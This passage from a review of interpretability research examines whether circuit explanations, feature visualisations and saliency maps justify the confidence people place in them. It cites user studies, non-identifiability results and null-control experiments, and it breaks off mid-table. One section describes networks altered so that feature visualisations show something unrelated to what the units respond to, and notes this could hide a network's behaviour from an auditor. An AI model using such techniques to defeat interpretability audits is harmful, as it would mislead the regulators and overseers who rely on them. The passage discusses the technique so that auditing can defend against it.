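After ten minutes of chatting, the group with the chart trusted its chatbots more than the other group did (5.60 against 5.13 on a seven-point scale, p = .042), a small to medium difference of 0.46 standard deviations. People with the chart rated its helpfulness 5.98 out of 7 and were keen to use it again. Yet they were no more confident than the other group that they could predict unintended behaviour. The two groups also revised their prompts about equally often, and their final chatbots scored similarly.

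Karny and colleagues suggest that the chart increased trust in some other way, such as through comfort from transparency or less uncertainty about how the system works. People may trust a process more because they can look into it, even if looking does not help them predict the outcome. That could be reasonable, just as someone might trust a bank more for publishing its accounts without being able to forecast its profits. A less favourable interpretation is that an attractive chart raised trust without giving people a good reason for it, which is the kind of effect we would expect from Trout's argument.

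We can't tell from this experiment which interpretation is right, partly because the chart may not have raised trust at all. The group that saw the chart already trusted its chatbots a little more beforehand, although that difference was not significant. The change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .437). Trust was also the only significant result among seven comparisons of answers that involved the final survey. If the chart had no effect on anything and the seven comparisons were independent, there would be a 30% chance of at least one falling below p = .05.

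The experiment also did not test whether the chart improved people's predictions. Participants predicted their chatbots' traits before the chart appeared, and afterwards they only rated how well they thought they could predict. A better test would collect new predictions at the end and compare them with what the chatbots did. Adding a group that saw a chart with shuffled scores would show whether trust depended on the information in the chart or merely on seeing a chart.

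The finding about people's predictions is also uncertain, because the study measured accuracy against the chart's scores rather than the chatbots' behaviour. By that measure, participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the team could analyse. They overestimated how encouraging (d = 1.19), honest (d = 1.06) and empathetic (d = 0.74) their chatbots would be, and underestimated how serious (d = −1.82) and sycophantic (d = −0.42) they would be, where d is the average error in standard deviations. Karny and colleagues interpret most of this as optimism, but part of the error may come from the scores.

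To check the scores, the team had another language model write system prompts expressing each trait at five levels, then measured how much of the variation in scores the requested level explained (R²). It explained 73–90% for empathy, sociability, formality, humour and toxicity, about 56% for sycophancy, and only 34% for hallucination (making things up). These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the team used the same prompts to choose which of the model's layers to read, picking the one with the best average result. Given the low figure for hallucination, there is little reason to trust the chart over a participant when they disagree about whether a chatbot will be truthful.

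People's predictions did correlate positively with the scores for all 15 traits. Karny and colleagues also acknowledge that converting coarse ratings to the chart's scale may have made the predictions look too extreme. The chart seems to have helped at least one participant, who asked for honesty, saw from the chart that the chatbot did not prioritise it, and then received false information.

### Learning to patch a language model

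The study closest to circuit research let newcomers do activation patching themselves. In *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), people typed prompts into a web page and saw a grid showing how a language model with 70 billion parameters processed each one. Each cell used a technique called the logit lens to show the tokens closest to the model's internal state at that layer and position. Users could patch an activation by dragging a cell from one prompt's grid to another's.

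The team first held a workshop in which 13 philosophy graduate students used the logit lens in a programming notebook. Nine of the ten who finished found signs of something interesting in their own prompts, such as near-rhymes appearing in the middle layers before the model completed a poem. They had much more trouble telling whether their findings generalized. Several had no opinion on whether the technique was reliable, or said they trusted it because of the people running the workshop rather than the results.

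After the workshop, some students were more confident that they could explain how language models produce text, and others were less confident. One who had studied computer science said, "I think I understand a lot less about how LLMs work". The students whose confidence fell had been the most confident at the start. Lincroft and colleagues interpret the drop as a correction, since these students were making competent observations.

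That interpretation would suggest that looking inside a model can reduce the illusion of understanding as well as increase it, but the team didn't test whether the students' new confidence was more accurate than the old. People who give very high ratings the first time also tend to give lower ones the second time, an effect called regression to the mean. With 13 students, there is no way to tell how much of the drop came from this.

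In the main experiment, the team randomly assigned 61 people with no formal background in AI to PatchLens or to Transformer Explainer, a popular interactive tutorial on how transformers are built. Afterwards everyone answered 13 multiple-choice questions about language models, then rated how well they could explain nine topics the questions covered.

The PatchLens group answered 7.44 questions correctly on average, and the Transformer Explainer group 8.66. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more, so Transformer Explainer may have taught people more, or the groups may have learned about the same amount. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 2.2 questions or more. One question depended on the word "weights", which Transformer Explainer used and the PatchLens tutorial did not.

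The PatchLens group scored lower than the Transformer Explainer group but rated its understanding about the same, at 3.45 out of 5 compared with 3.30. When the team converted the ratings to the same 0–100% scale as the scores, the PatchLens group's ratings were on average 4.8 percentage points above its scores, while the Transformer Explainer group's were 10.5 points below. Ratings were higher than scores on six of the nine topics for PatchLens and on one for Transformer Explainer.

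These figures are weak evidence that direct contact with a model's internals makes people overrate their knowledge. The conversion treats a rating of 3 out of 5 as a claim to know half the answers, but no participant made that claim. A slightly different conversion would have made the PatchLens group look well calibrated and the other group even more underconfident. Fifteen people also gave all nine topics the same rating. Still, in both groups, people who rated themselves higher overall tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.52.

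The questions are a bigger limitation. They covered general facts, for instance that models produce text one token at a time and that a confident answer may be wrong. None asked people to predict the result of a patch, the skill PatchLens had let them practise. The tool might have improved that skill considerably, or only made people feel that it had. PatchLens did make people more active. Of its 32 users, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of 29 for Transformer Explainer.

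Lincroft and colleagues point out that neither technique's output shows its limits. The logit lens shows information that is present at some layer, but the model may never use it. A single patch supports a claim about only one location for one pair of prompts. Researchers know to add these qualifications. The tool's explanations mention them, but the team concludes that the warnings need to appear next to each result and says the current version does this only partly.

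### Specialists reading circuits

None of these experiments tested interpretability researchers on circuits. Lincroft and colleagues note that almost all the evidence about how people read interpretability results comes from non-mechanistic methods. Experiments that test what specialists understand after reading a circuit diagram or paper are hard to find, and may not exist.

The evidence on whether expertise helps people use explanations is mixed. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, describes one study in which novices gained less from explanations than experts did and were more likely to be satisfied without good reason. It also reports that experts tend to be more confident in their judgments, which may or may not be justified. In the second experiment by Borowski and colleagues, with 23 people, those familiar with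 image networks predicted units' responses no better than lay people did, although a group that small could hide a moderate difference. The professional data scientists in the study by Kaur and colleagues still missed most of the problems.

An experiment on specialists would take little work to prepare, because a small model's responses to ablation are easy to measure. The experimenters would find a circuit for a task that nobody has published on, so that participants could not answer from memory, and write it up in the usual way. They would also run several hundred ablations and patches that the write-up does not mention, and withhold the results from the participants.

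They would then recruit people who have published circuit research, other machine learning researchers, and newcomers. Half of each group would read the full write-up, with named components, a diagram and a story. The other half would see the same measurements with neutral labels such as "head 5.3" and no story. Everyone would predict the results of 40 of the unpublished experiments, give a probability that each prediction is correct, and then rate how well they understand the circuit.

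If the experimenters picked 40 experiments with surprising results, such as the backup heads in GPT-2 small, even well-calibrated people would look overconfident. If they picked at random, most ablations would change very little, and participants could do well by always predicting no effect. A reasonable compromise is to draw 20 each at random from the experiments with large and small effects, and to tell participants how they were chosen.

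If the story raised people's accuracy as much as their confidence, their feeling of understanding would be justified. If it raised only their confidence, Trout's worry would apply to specialists, at least for that circuit. If it improved their predictions but raised their confidence even more, the story would be worth reading, but readers would need to discount how sure it makes them feel.

Such an experiment would need about 24 people per version to detect a 10-point difference in overconfidence with 80% probability. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 95 per version, which may be more circuit specialists than the experimenters could recruit. These estimates assume that individuals' true overconfidence has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and that people answer about 70% of 40 questions correctly. Luck in answering the questions then adds noise with a standard deviation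 of about 7 points, for a combined standard deviation of about 12. The experimenters could reduce the number of people needed by having each person read two circuits, one in each version.

The experimenters could also let some participants run 20 ablations of their own before answering, to test whether experimenting corrects overconfidence or only makes people more confident. They could repeat the questions a month later, without the write-up, to test whether specialists forget the qualifications to a circuit explanation sooner than the explanation itself.

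## Experiments that count the explanations fitting one network

Even a specialist who remembers every qualification to a circuit explanation could be wrong, because a different explanation might pass the same tests. Researchers who publish a circuit normally show that one explanation passes and seldom search for others. Readers therefore have no particular reason to think that other explanations exist, and they tend to prefer a single coherent account anyway.

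Statisticians call a model identifiable if data can determine its parameters uniquely. Méloux and colleagues similarly call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that passes a given set of tests. To find out whether circuit explanations are identifiable, they trained networks small enough for a computer to check huge numbers of candidate explanations. They counted two explanations as rivals only if both covered the same behaviour in the same kind of terms but gave different algorithms or placed the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

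### Two search strategies

Some researchers first find a circuit that reproduces a behaviour and then work out what its parts do. The usual test of such a circuit is circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different answers:

circuit error = (1/|X|) Σₓ 1[C(x) ≠ M(x)]

Here X is the set of test inputs, C(x) is the circuit's answer to input x, M(x) is the model's, and 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A circuit that disagrees with the model on 10 of 200 inputs has an error of 5%.

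Other researchers first propose an algorithm and then look for places inside the network where it might be running. An algorithm has intermediate variables, and the researcher claims that particular neurons hold each of them. To test the claim for a variable v, the researcher picks two inputs, a base b and a source s, and runs the algorithm on b while giving v the value it takes on s. The researcher then runs the network on b, but sets the neurons V that supposedly hold v to their activations on s. If the claim is right, the two outputs match. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of all pairs of inputs for which they do:

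IIA = (1/n²) Σ_b Σ_s 1[A(b, v from s) = N(b, V from s)]

where n is the number of possible inputs, A is the algorithm's output and N is the network's.

Méloux and colleagues mainly used XOR, a function of two inputs that outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One way to compute it is to find A OR B, find A NAND B (which is 1 unless both inputs are 1), and output 1 if both results are 1. On the base input (0, 0), OR is 0 and NAND is 1. On the source input (0, 1), OR is 1. If that value replaces the base's OR, the algorithm outputs 1, the wrong answer for (0, 0). A network that runs this algorithm should make the same mistake when a researcher swaps in its OR neurons' activations from the source. XOR has four possible inputs, so a full test covers 16 pairs of base and source. The test is demanding because the network has to match the algorithm's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

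### The XOR network

The study's main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. Méloux and colleagues listed every possible circuit in it and ran each one as if it were a separate network. They found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy (zero circuit error).

They then tried to interpret every neuron in each circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. An interpretation counted as exact if each neuron's activations split cleanly into a range for 0 and a range for 1, and the resulting gates were consistent with one another. A diagram in the paper shows 25 exact interpretations for this network, but the text gives an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in total. The paper does not explain the difference. By either count, a researcher who found one circuit and one interpretation of it would have missed most of the possibilities.

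Starting from algorithms led to the same problem. The team tested only two candidates and found 159 ways of mapping them onto the network with a perfect IIA of 1. A mapping specifies which neurons hold each variable and which activations count as 0 or 1, so one algorithm can have many. Both algorithms had perfect mappings, but the algorithms conflict. The one with OR and NAND distinguishes (0, 0) from (1, 1) at its first step, since OR is 0 for the first input and 1 for the second. The other checks whether only A is 1 and whether only B is 1. Both checks fail for both inputs, so it treats them identically from the start. Someone who tested only one of these algorithms would have a short, satisfying explanation with a perfect score on a causal test.

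The team repeated the experiment on many more networks, with hidden layers two to five neurons wide. As the width increased, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. The circuit counts are underestimates, because the team counted only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the options to one.

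### How rivals should affect confidence

Passing a test supports an explanation to the extent that other explanations would have failed it. Suppose a researcher gives a story a 20% chance of being true before testing it. The story is certain to pass if it is true. Of the other possibilities, which have an 80% chance between them, some are rivals that are also certain to pass, and the rest have a 5% chance of passing by luck. If r is the combined prior probability of the rivals, then after the story passes its probability is

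0.2 / (0.2 + r + 0.05 × (0.8 − r))

| Prior probability of rivals that would also pass | Probability of the story after it passes |
|---|---|
| 0% | 83% |
| 20% | 47% |
| 40% | 32% |
| 80% | 20% |

In the last row, every alternative explanation would also have passed, so the researcher learns nothing from the test. A researcher who never looks for alternatives is in effect assuming that the first row applies. The researcher's explanation passes in every row, so feeling that they understand the network doesn't help them tell which row they are in.

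The calculation applies to an explanation as a whole. If every competing explanation includes the claim that a particular neuron is necessary, confidence in that claim needn't fall, however many explanations there are.

### Scoring the indirect object circuit

Language models are far too large for anyone to list all their circuits, but researchers have published rival accounts of smaller networks, such as those trained on group operations. Before anyone counted explanations this way, researchers had found a related problem with the best-known language model circuit, which completes sentences about Mary and John. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept that circuit fixed and showed that its faithfulness scores depended on the method of testing.

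Wang and colleagues got their score of 87% by mean-ablating whole heads and counting a head as part of the circuit only at particular positions in the sentence. Miller and colleagues tried ablating individual connections between components, using values from a single other sentence instead of averages, and ignoring positions. Some combinations of these choices scored above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did, and others scored below 0%, meaning it favoured the wrong name. When they ablated connections and took positions into account, which they think best represents the original hypothesis, the median score was well over 100%.

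The circuit's score even depended on the order of averaging and dividing. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all sentences, then divided the circuit's average by the full model's. Taking the ratio for each sentence first and then averaging gave much higher scores. For example, if the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1 and the circuit's are 3 and 2, the averages are equal and the first method gives 100%. The second method averages 75% and 200%, which gives 137.5%. The circuit matched the model reasonably well on average but not on many individual sentences, and a few sentences had scores of tens of thousands of percent.

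Miller and colleagues do not think that one method is always right, because different methods test different things. Under zero ablation, a circuit has to include the parts that determine that the next word should be a name. Mean ablation supplies that information, so the circuit only has to choose between names. A score of "87% faithful" therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which method the researchers used. No two of the seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues compared had used the same one.

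### Searching again with other data and settings

A researcher can also rerun the whole search for a circuit and see whether it finds the same one. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard did this in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) with a popular family of automated methods that estimate each connection's importance from gradients. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of the newer, larger Llama-3.2-1B on three standard tasks. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

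They first made 100 new datasets for each task by drawing examples at random from the original, with repeats allowed, and searched for a circuit on each. The average overlap between circuits was 0.56, which means that two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. A sample drawn this way leaves out more than a third of the original examples, so the result partly reflects having less data. When they paraphrased the prompts, the overlap was 0.80, which they tentatively suggest as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Circuits in the Llama models varied more than those in GPT-2 small.

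Changing the method's settings had a larger effect. In one of the Llama models, two reasonable settings for the same task could give circuits with almost nothing in common, partly because a connection's importance varies from one input to the next. In GPT-2 small, the team measured each connection's importance exactly instead of approximating it with gradients, and the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the average.

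These results measure instability, which better methods or more data might reduce. Méloux and colleagues distinguish it from non-identifiability, which would remain even with unlimited data. The results do not show that many different explanations pass the tests, because some of the circuits plainly failed. On the task with Mary and John, the circuits for the instruction-tuned Llama model had between 3 and 12 connections, and most disagreed with the full model on 69% of inputs. Instability is still a good reason to distrust a circuit from a single search.

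The largest test of this kind reused GPT-2 small and the sentences about Mary and John. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, wanted to know whether circuits could serve as evidence under the European Union's AI Act, which requires the makers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. For that, two competent auditors with the same model and the same tool should reach compatible conclusions. Mahale therefore listed choices that published implementations had made on seven matters, such as how to ablate, how to score a circuit and how large it may be, and ran 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced circuits that met their own thresholds. A fixed piece of code then turned each circuit into a simple claim, such as "mostly early layers, many components".

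Two combinations of choices picked at random gave different claims 73.2% of the time. This flip rate is about 1 − Σp², where each p is the share of combinations that gave a particular claim. The most common claim (41.1% of combinations) placed the behaviour in many early-layer components, and the next (28.5%) placed it in a few late-layer components. The median overlap between two circuits was only 4%. Fixing the scoring method, the most influential choice, still left a flip rate of 59.4%.

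Circuit size accounts for much of this disagreement. When Mahale removed size from the claims and compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to 27.1%. Random circuits of equal size disagreed more often than the discovered ones, so the methods do better than chance. The 73.2% figure also gives every combination equal weight, including many that produced poor circuits. About a third of the circuits had only ten of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections, and the smallest ones chose the right name about half the time, no better than chance. An auditor could have defended the settings that led to these circuits, but few specialists would accept them as explanations.

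### Choosing the circuit with the best score

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the circuit with the highest faithfulness score is the best choice when a search finds several of the same size. Their main faithfulness score measured how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's on one set of prompts. They then judged each circuit by how often it gave the full model's answer on 100 new prompts or, for one task, how often it gave a correct answer.

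Four automated search methods found circuits for four tasks in pretrained language models. Depending on the method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts in 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs of circuits that the method produced. The study also made variants of published circuits by swapping some connections for others. For the circuit about Mary and John, the score ranked the published version and a variant in the wrong order in 4.4% of pairs when ablation used values from other prompts, and in 33.9% when it used averages, as Wang and colleagues had.

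Most of these mistakes were small. When the score picked the worse circuit in a pair from an automated search, that circuit was on average only one or two percentage points worse. With 100 prompts and three ablations of each, one point is about three answers, so some of these differences were probably due to chance. The larger mistakes came mostly from cruder ablations. With zero ablation, when the score picked the worse variant of a circuit for comparing years, that variant was about 25 points worse on average.

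Geng and colleagues attribute the score's wrong orderings to ablation. When researchers replace everything outside a circuit, the parts inside receive unusual inputs, and one circuit may perform better on these than another without being closer to what the model normally does. To test this, the team took 100 wrongly ordered pairs and restored some of the model's normal activations around the circuits, which corrected the order in 96. But they allowed up to 50 attempts per pair and needed only one to work on both the original and the new prompts, so the 96 is weaker evidence than it seems. Their standard for the better circuit also relies on ablation, so it can't show which circuit is closer to the real mechanism.

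### One mechanism in several descriptions

Many rival explanations may describe the same mechanism in different amounts of detail, as some in the XOR study seem to. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in a second XOR network. In some, a certain neuron computes NAND, and in others it computes NOR, which is 1 only when both inputs are 0. The cut-off points in the list imply that the neuron has three levels of activation, depending on whether none, one or both of the inputs are 1. NAND groups the levels for none and one, while NOR groups the levels for one and both. A single finer description, that the neuron tracks how many inputs are 1, would replace both.

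Other pairs differ even less. Two of the interpretations disagree only about whether one neuron copies an earlier NAND gate or computes the OR of that gate and a NOR gate. These would give different outputs only if the NAND were 0 and the NOR were 1, which no input can cause. So the 45,543 interpretations are not all separate mechanisms, although the two algorithms that disagree about (0, 0) and (1, 1) do conflict.

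Makou and colleagues found strong evidence for this reply in language models. In their copying task, a model is given a sequence of unrelated words, then the start of it again, and has to continue it. They searched for circuits separately with rare words, common words, two groups in between, and a mixture. Running three searches for each of these five conditions in five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, gave 75 circuits. In the largest model, even circuits from the same group of words overlapped by only 0.385 on average.

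Connections that appeared in the circuits for only one condition helped on the other conditions 81–97% as much as on that one, so differences between the diagrams don't show that models handle rare and common words differently. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of the circuits' performance. The circuits were not completely interchangeable, though. In the largest model, circuits found with the more common words got 71.7% on rarer ones, while circuits found with the rarer words got 92.1% on more common ones.

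The team also checked that their methods could detect a real difference. They trained small networks to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another, and confirmed by ablation that six of these networks used different parts for the two tasks. In all six, the search found clearly different circuits, and connections specific to one task did not help with the other.

The scoring method had hidden part of the variation. Many studies count all of a component's outgoing connections as part of the circuit, even if the search selected only one. When Makou and colleagues scored the connections common to all five conditions this way, accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher than when they kept only those connections. A high score can therefore depend on connections that are not in the circuit's diagram.

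Mahale argues that the circuits in the larger test do not work like this. Any two of them were both right or both wrong on about 60% of sentences, almost exactly the rate expected by chance given how often each was right. The argument is good for circuits that work badly, which plainly don't share a working mechanism, but weaker for accurate ones. Two circuits that are each right 95% of the time will agree on about 90% of sentences by chance, and their few mistakes could fall on different sentences even if both are imperfect copies of one mechanism.

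The studies are easier to reconcile given what each one varied. Makou and colleagues used one search method, with settings chosen to give reasonably faithful circuits, and changed the words. Mahale changed the method and kept many weak circuits. Competing circuits may often be versions of one mechanism if they come from a careful, consistent search, but may not be if they come from different methods.

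The general account of copying, in which one type of head marks what came before each word and another uses the mark to find the next word, fits nearly all the circuits that Makou and colleagues found. The claim that a particular connection belongs to the circuit is much less secure. General claims hold up better partly because they are less specific, and the most general ones only restate the behaviour. Circuits that share parts also may not share a mechanism. Makou and colleagues describe research in which the same Name Mover Head carried different internal signals for different sentence templates, even though its general role stayed the same.

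### From small networks to large ones

Experiments on small networks may overstate how many explanations would fit a language model. XOR has only four inputs, so a circuit has to match the network on just those four, whereas a language model circuit has to match the model on many different sentences. Language models also perform many tasks, which may reduce the number of alternative explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of the same size on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, then levelled off.

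Size had the opposite effect from training in Méloux and colleagues' experiments, where wider networks had far more explanations. In a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers, although those layers were about as small as the XOR network. In the Pythia models, circuits from repeated searches overlapped less in the larger models than in the smallest one. Nobody has counted the explanations that fit a large language model, and the effects of size and training may not balance out. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why it would.

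### Prediction and control

Pragmatists, who ask only that an explanation help people predict and control the network, can accept several explanations that do this equally well. Méloux and colleagues point to physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics use different terms but make identical predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. Méloux and colleagues also suggest that interpretability may never be able to single out one explanation.

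The comparison works only if the rivals agree on everything that people want to predict. The two physical theories provably do, but circuit explanations that pass the same tests may disagree on other inputs or interventions, so pragmatists also have a reason to look for rival explanations.

When two explanations predict different results, a researcher can run the experiment and drop the one that fails. For example, the two XOR interpretations that differ only when NAND is 0 and NOR is 1 could be tested this way. No ordinary input produces that combination, but a researcher could create it by patching in the NAND neuron's activation from a run on (1, 1) and the NOR neuron's from a run on (0, 0). The neuron that the interpretations disagree about would then have to match one of them.

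## Control tests in which a clear picture or story is wrong

Researchers can also test the method that produced an explanation. In a null control, they run the method where the mechanism it is meant to reveal cannot exist, such as in a network with random weights. If the method still produces a clear and satisfying answer, getting one from a trained network is weaker evidence than it seems.

The best-known null control comes from neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and analysed the data without correcting for the number of comparisons. Parts of its brain seemed to be active. A scan tests thousands of spots, so some will pass the threshold by chance. Circuit researchers could make the same mistake. If they test all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, they should expect about seven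 to look important even if none are.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability now produces false findings like the brain activity detected in the dead salmon, and that its problem is harder to fix. Neuroscientists could adjust their statistics, but for many questions about a network, more than one explanation fits even a complete record of its computations, as with the XOR network.

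Control tests check whether the things that make people confident in an explanation, such as a recognisable picture or a large effect from patching, also appear when the explanation is false. They do not measure anyone's confidence.

### Saliency maps of random networks

A saliency map highlights the pixels that seem to matter most to an image classifier's decision. If the classifier answers "bird" and the map outlines the bird, the map looks like a good explanation. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned.

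The first test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers in 17 steps, starting with the layers nearest the output, and redrew the maps after each step. The GradCAM maps changed substantially, as they should, and so did maps of the plain gradient, which measures how much the classifier's score changes when each pixel changes slightly. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed, even when every weight was random.

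In its second test, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than guessing on new images, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of a handwritten digit.

Maps from two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, can mislead the eye. Randomizing the top layers scrambled positive and negative values, so the correlation between the old and new maps fell almost to zero. But a person could still make out the bird in the maps after several more steps. Gradient-times-input multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient, and integrated gradients does something similar. The background pixels in an image of a handwritten digit are zero, so the product there is always zero, and the digit's shape appears in the map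 whatever the network has learned.

Adebayo and colleagues also found that an edge detector, which doesn't use a trained model, makes pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps. They warn of confirmation bias, since anyone who sees the bird's edges highlighted can easily take them for the network's reasons.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the random-weights test depend on the images. The researchers used images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one model to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object each model was trained to identify, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. When a picture has only one main object, a map that outlines it may reflect the network or just the picture. The 2018 result therefore shows that a Guided Backpropagation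 map of an ordinary photograph is poor evidence of what the network learned, but it doesn't show that the method always fails.

Other methods have passed the original test. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduced a classifier whose own saliency maps changed a great deal when the researchers randomised the weights. This shows that the maps depend on the weights, but they could still highlight the wrong pixels.

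### Networks built to mislead feature visualisation

Feature visualisations gave people little help in predicting what a unit responds to, and they can also be entirely wrong. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Robert Geirhos and his colleagues altered image networks so that the visualisations showed something unrelated to how the units respond to photographs.

They began with a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to donuts. They then trained a small classifier E to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for the kind of synthetic image that a visualisation algorithm makes, which it did correctly 99.5% of the time. Finally, they added a unit A that works like this, where k is a large number:

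A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

When the input is a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A equals F. When someone runs the visualisation algorithm, E is 0, so the second term is zero and A equals D. Visualising A therefore produces a picture of a donut, even though A responds to feathers in photographs and ignores donuts.

Altering a well-known network's whole final layer to produce misleading visualisations lowered its accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A small change to the design made the visualisations show the Mona Lisa. In another network, a different method gave all 512 units in a layer nearly the same visualisation, with no loss of accuracy.

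Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a circuit like this, so the experiment mainly matters for auditing. A company that controls its network could hide what the network does from a regulator who relies on feature visualisations.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a more general limit on feature visualisations, which show roughly where a unit's response peaks. Even someone who knows exactly which inputs give a unit's highest and lowest values, and what those values are, can't in general guarantee a better prediction for other inputs than guessing halfway between those values. This is true for neural networks and for several simpler kinds of function. The exceptions include constant functions and straight-line functions of a single number.

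This is a worst-case result. Visualisations of real units seem to be more reliable, since people in the experiments by Zimmermann and colleagues did somewhat better than chance with them. Visualisations can therefore still be useful, but the proof shows that they need support from other evidence. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using them to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always combining them with other methods.

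### One neuron with several meanings

Many labels for neurons and heads come from reading the inputs that activate them most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested this practice in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, using an early Google language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. They treated each number in the final layer as a neuron and searched four collections of text for the sentences that activated it most.

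Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 included several asking about the meaning of a song. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they included event descriptions that began with a date, and among sentences from novels, they included people taking things out of coats and briefcases. A researcher who used only one collection could have labeled the neuron clearly and confidently, but another collection would have led to a different label. The team found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections.

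As a test of how much a pattern means, two people examined each set of ten sentences without knowing how it had been chosen. Some sets were the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron, some were those that most strongly activated a random direction (a random mixture of all the neurons), and some were drawn at random.

| How the team chose the ten sentences | Number of sets | Both people found a pattern |
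|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Highest activation of a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| At random | 29 | 14% |

People found patterns about six times as often in a neuron's top sentences as in random sets of the same size, so they weren't just imagining the patterns. But they found patterns no more often for neurons than for random directions, so a pattern gives no reason to think that a neuron is a meaningful unit of the model.

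Bolukbasi and colleagues think the patterns arise because BERT gives similar lists of numbers to sentences on similar topics, so the sentences at the far end of any direction tend to resemble one another. Because the four collections occupy different regions, each has a different cluster of similar sentences at that end. The patterns found also depend on the annotator, since one found an average of 0.56 per set and another found 1.6.

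BERT does have some consistent directions. The team counted how often common words appeared as a neuron's activation rose. For about 2% of neuron-word pairs, the count rose or fell steadily in all four collections, far more than chance would produce. The experiment therefore shows that the top sentences from one collection are too weak a test of what a neuron means, not that neurons are meaningless.

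*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar, more recent case. Research from 2024 found a feature for refusing requests in a model's activations on chat conversations, but the feature did not generalise to ordinary web text. The paper also explains why more examples of the same kind don't help. If every doctor in a dataset is male and every man is a doctor, no number of examples from it can show whether a neuron responds to doctors or to men. Wang and colleagues used one kind of sentence to work out what most of their attention heads do, so labels such as "Name Mover" could have the same problem, though the measurements they repeated on random text help guard against it.

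### Patching a direction that the model does not use

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that one kind of activation patching can point to the wrong place. Looking at examples can also mislead, but researchers usually expect an intervention such as patching to be safer.

Information in a network is often spread over many neurons, so replacing a whole component's activation may be too crude. Subspace patching replaces only the part of the activation that lies along a chosen direction. If b is the activation on the prompt that the model is running, a is the activation on another prompt, and v is a direction of length 1, then

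patched activation = b + ((a − b) · v) v

Suppose a component holds just two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and passes 2h₂ to the rest of the network. The first number, h₁, is disconnected because nothing uses it, but it happens to be −1 when "Mary" is the first name in the sentence and 1 when "Mary" is the second. The other number, h₂, is dormant, meaning it stays at 0 for every normal input, though changing it would change the output. So on normal inputs the component always passes on 0 and plays no part in the model's answer.

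Now a researcher patches it along v = (1, 1)/√2, the direction halfway between the axes for the two numbers. With b = (−1, 0) and a = (1, 0), the difference a − b is (2, 0), and its component along v is √2. Adding √2 v = (1, 1) to b gives (0, 1).

| What the researcher replaces | Patched activation | What the component passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| h₁ only | (1, 0) | 0 |
| h₂ only | (−1, 0) | 0 |
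| Both numbers | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The part along v | (0, 1) | 2 |

Only the last patch has an effect, and it puts the component into a state that no normal input produces. The difference between the prompts comes from the disconnected number, and the effect on the output comes from the dormant number. The researcher may wrongly conclude from this effect that v is where the network stores the order of the names.

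Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small. They looked for the signal that gives the Name Movers the position of the right name, first or second. They searched an MLP between the S-Inhibition Heads and the Name Movers that, according to Wang and colleagues, contributes little to the task. The MLP computes 3,072 numbers and compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which automatically looks for the direction whose patching best produces a chosen change in the model's output. They also searched the residual stream just after that layer.

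| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
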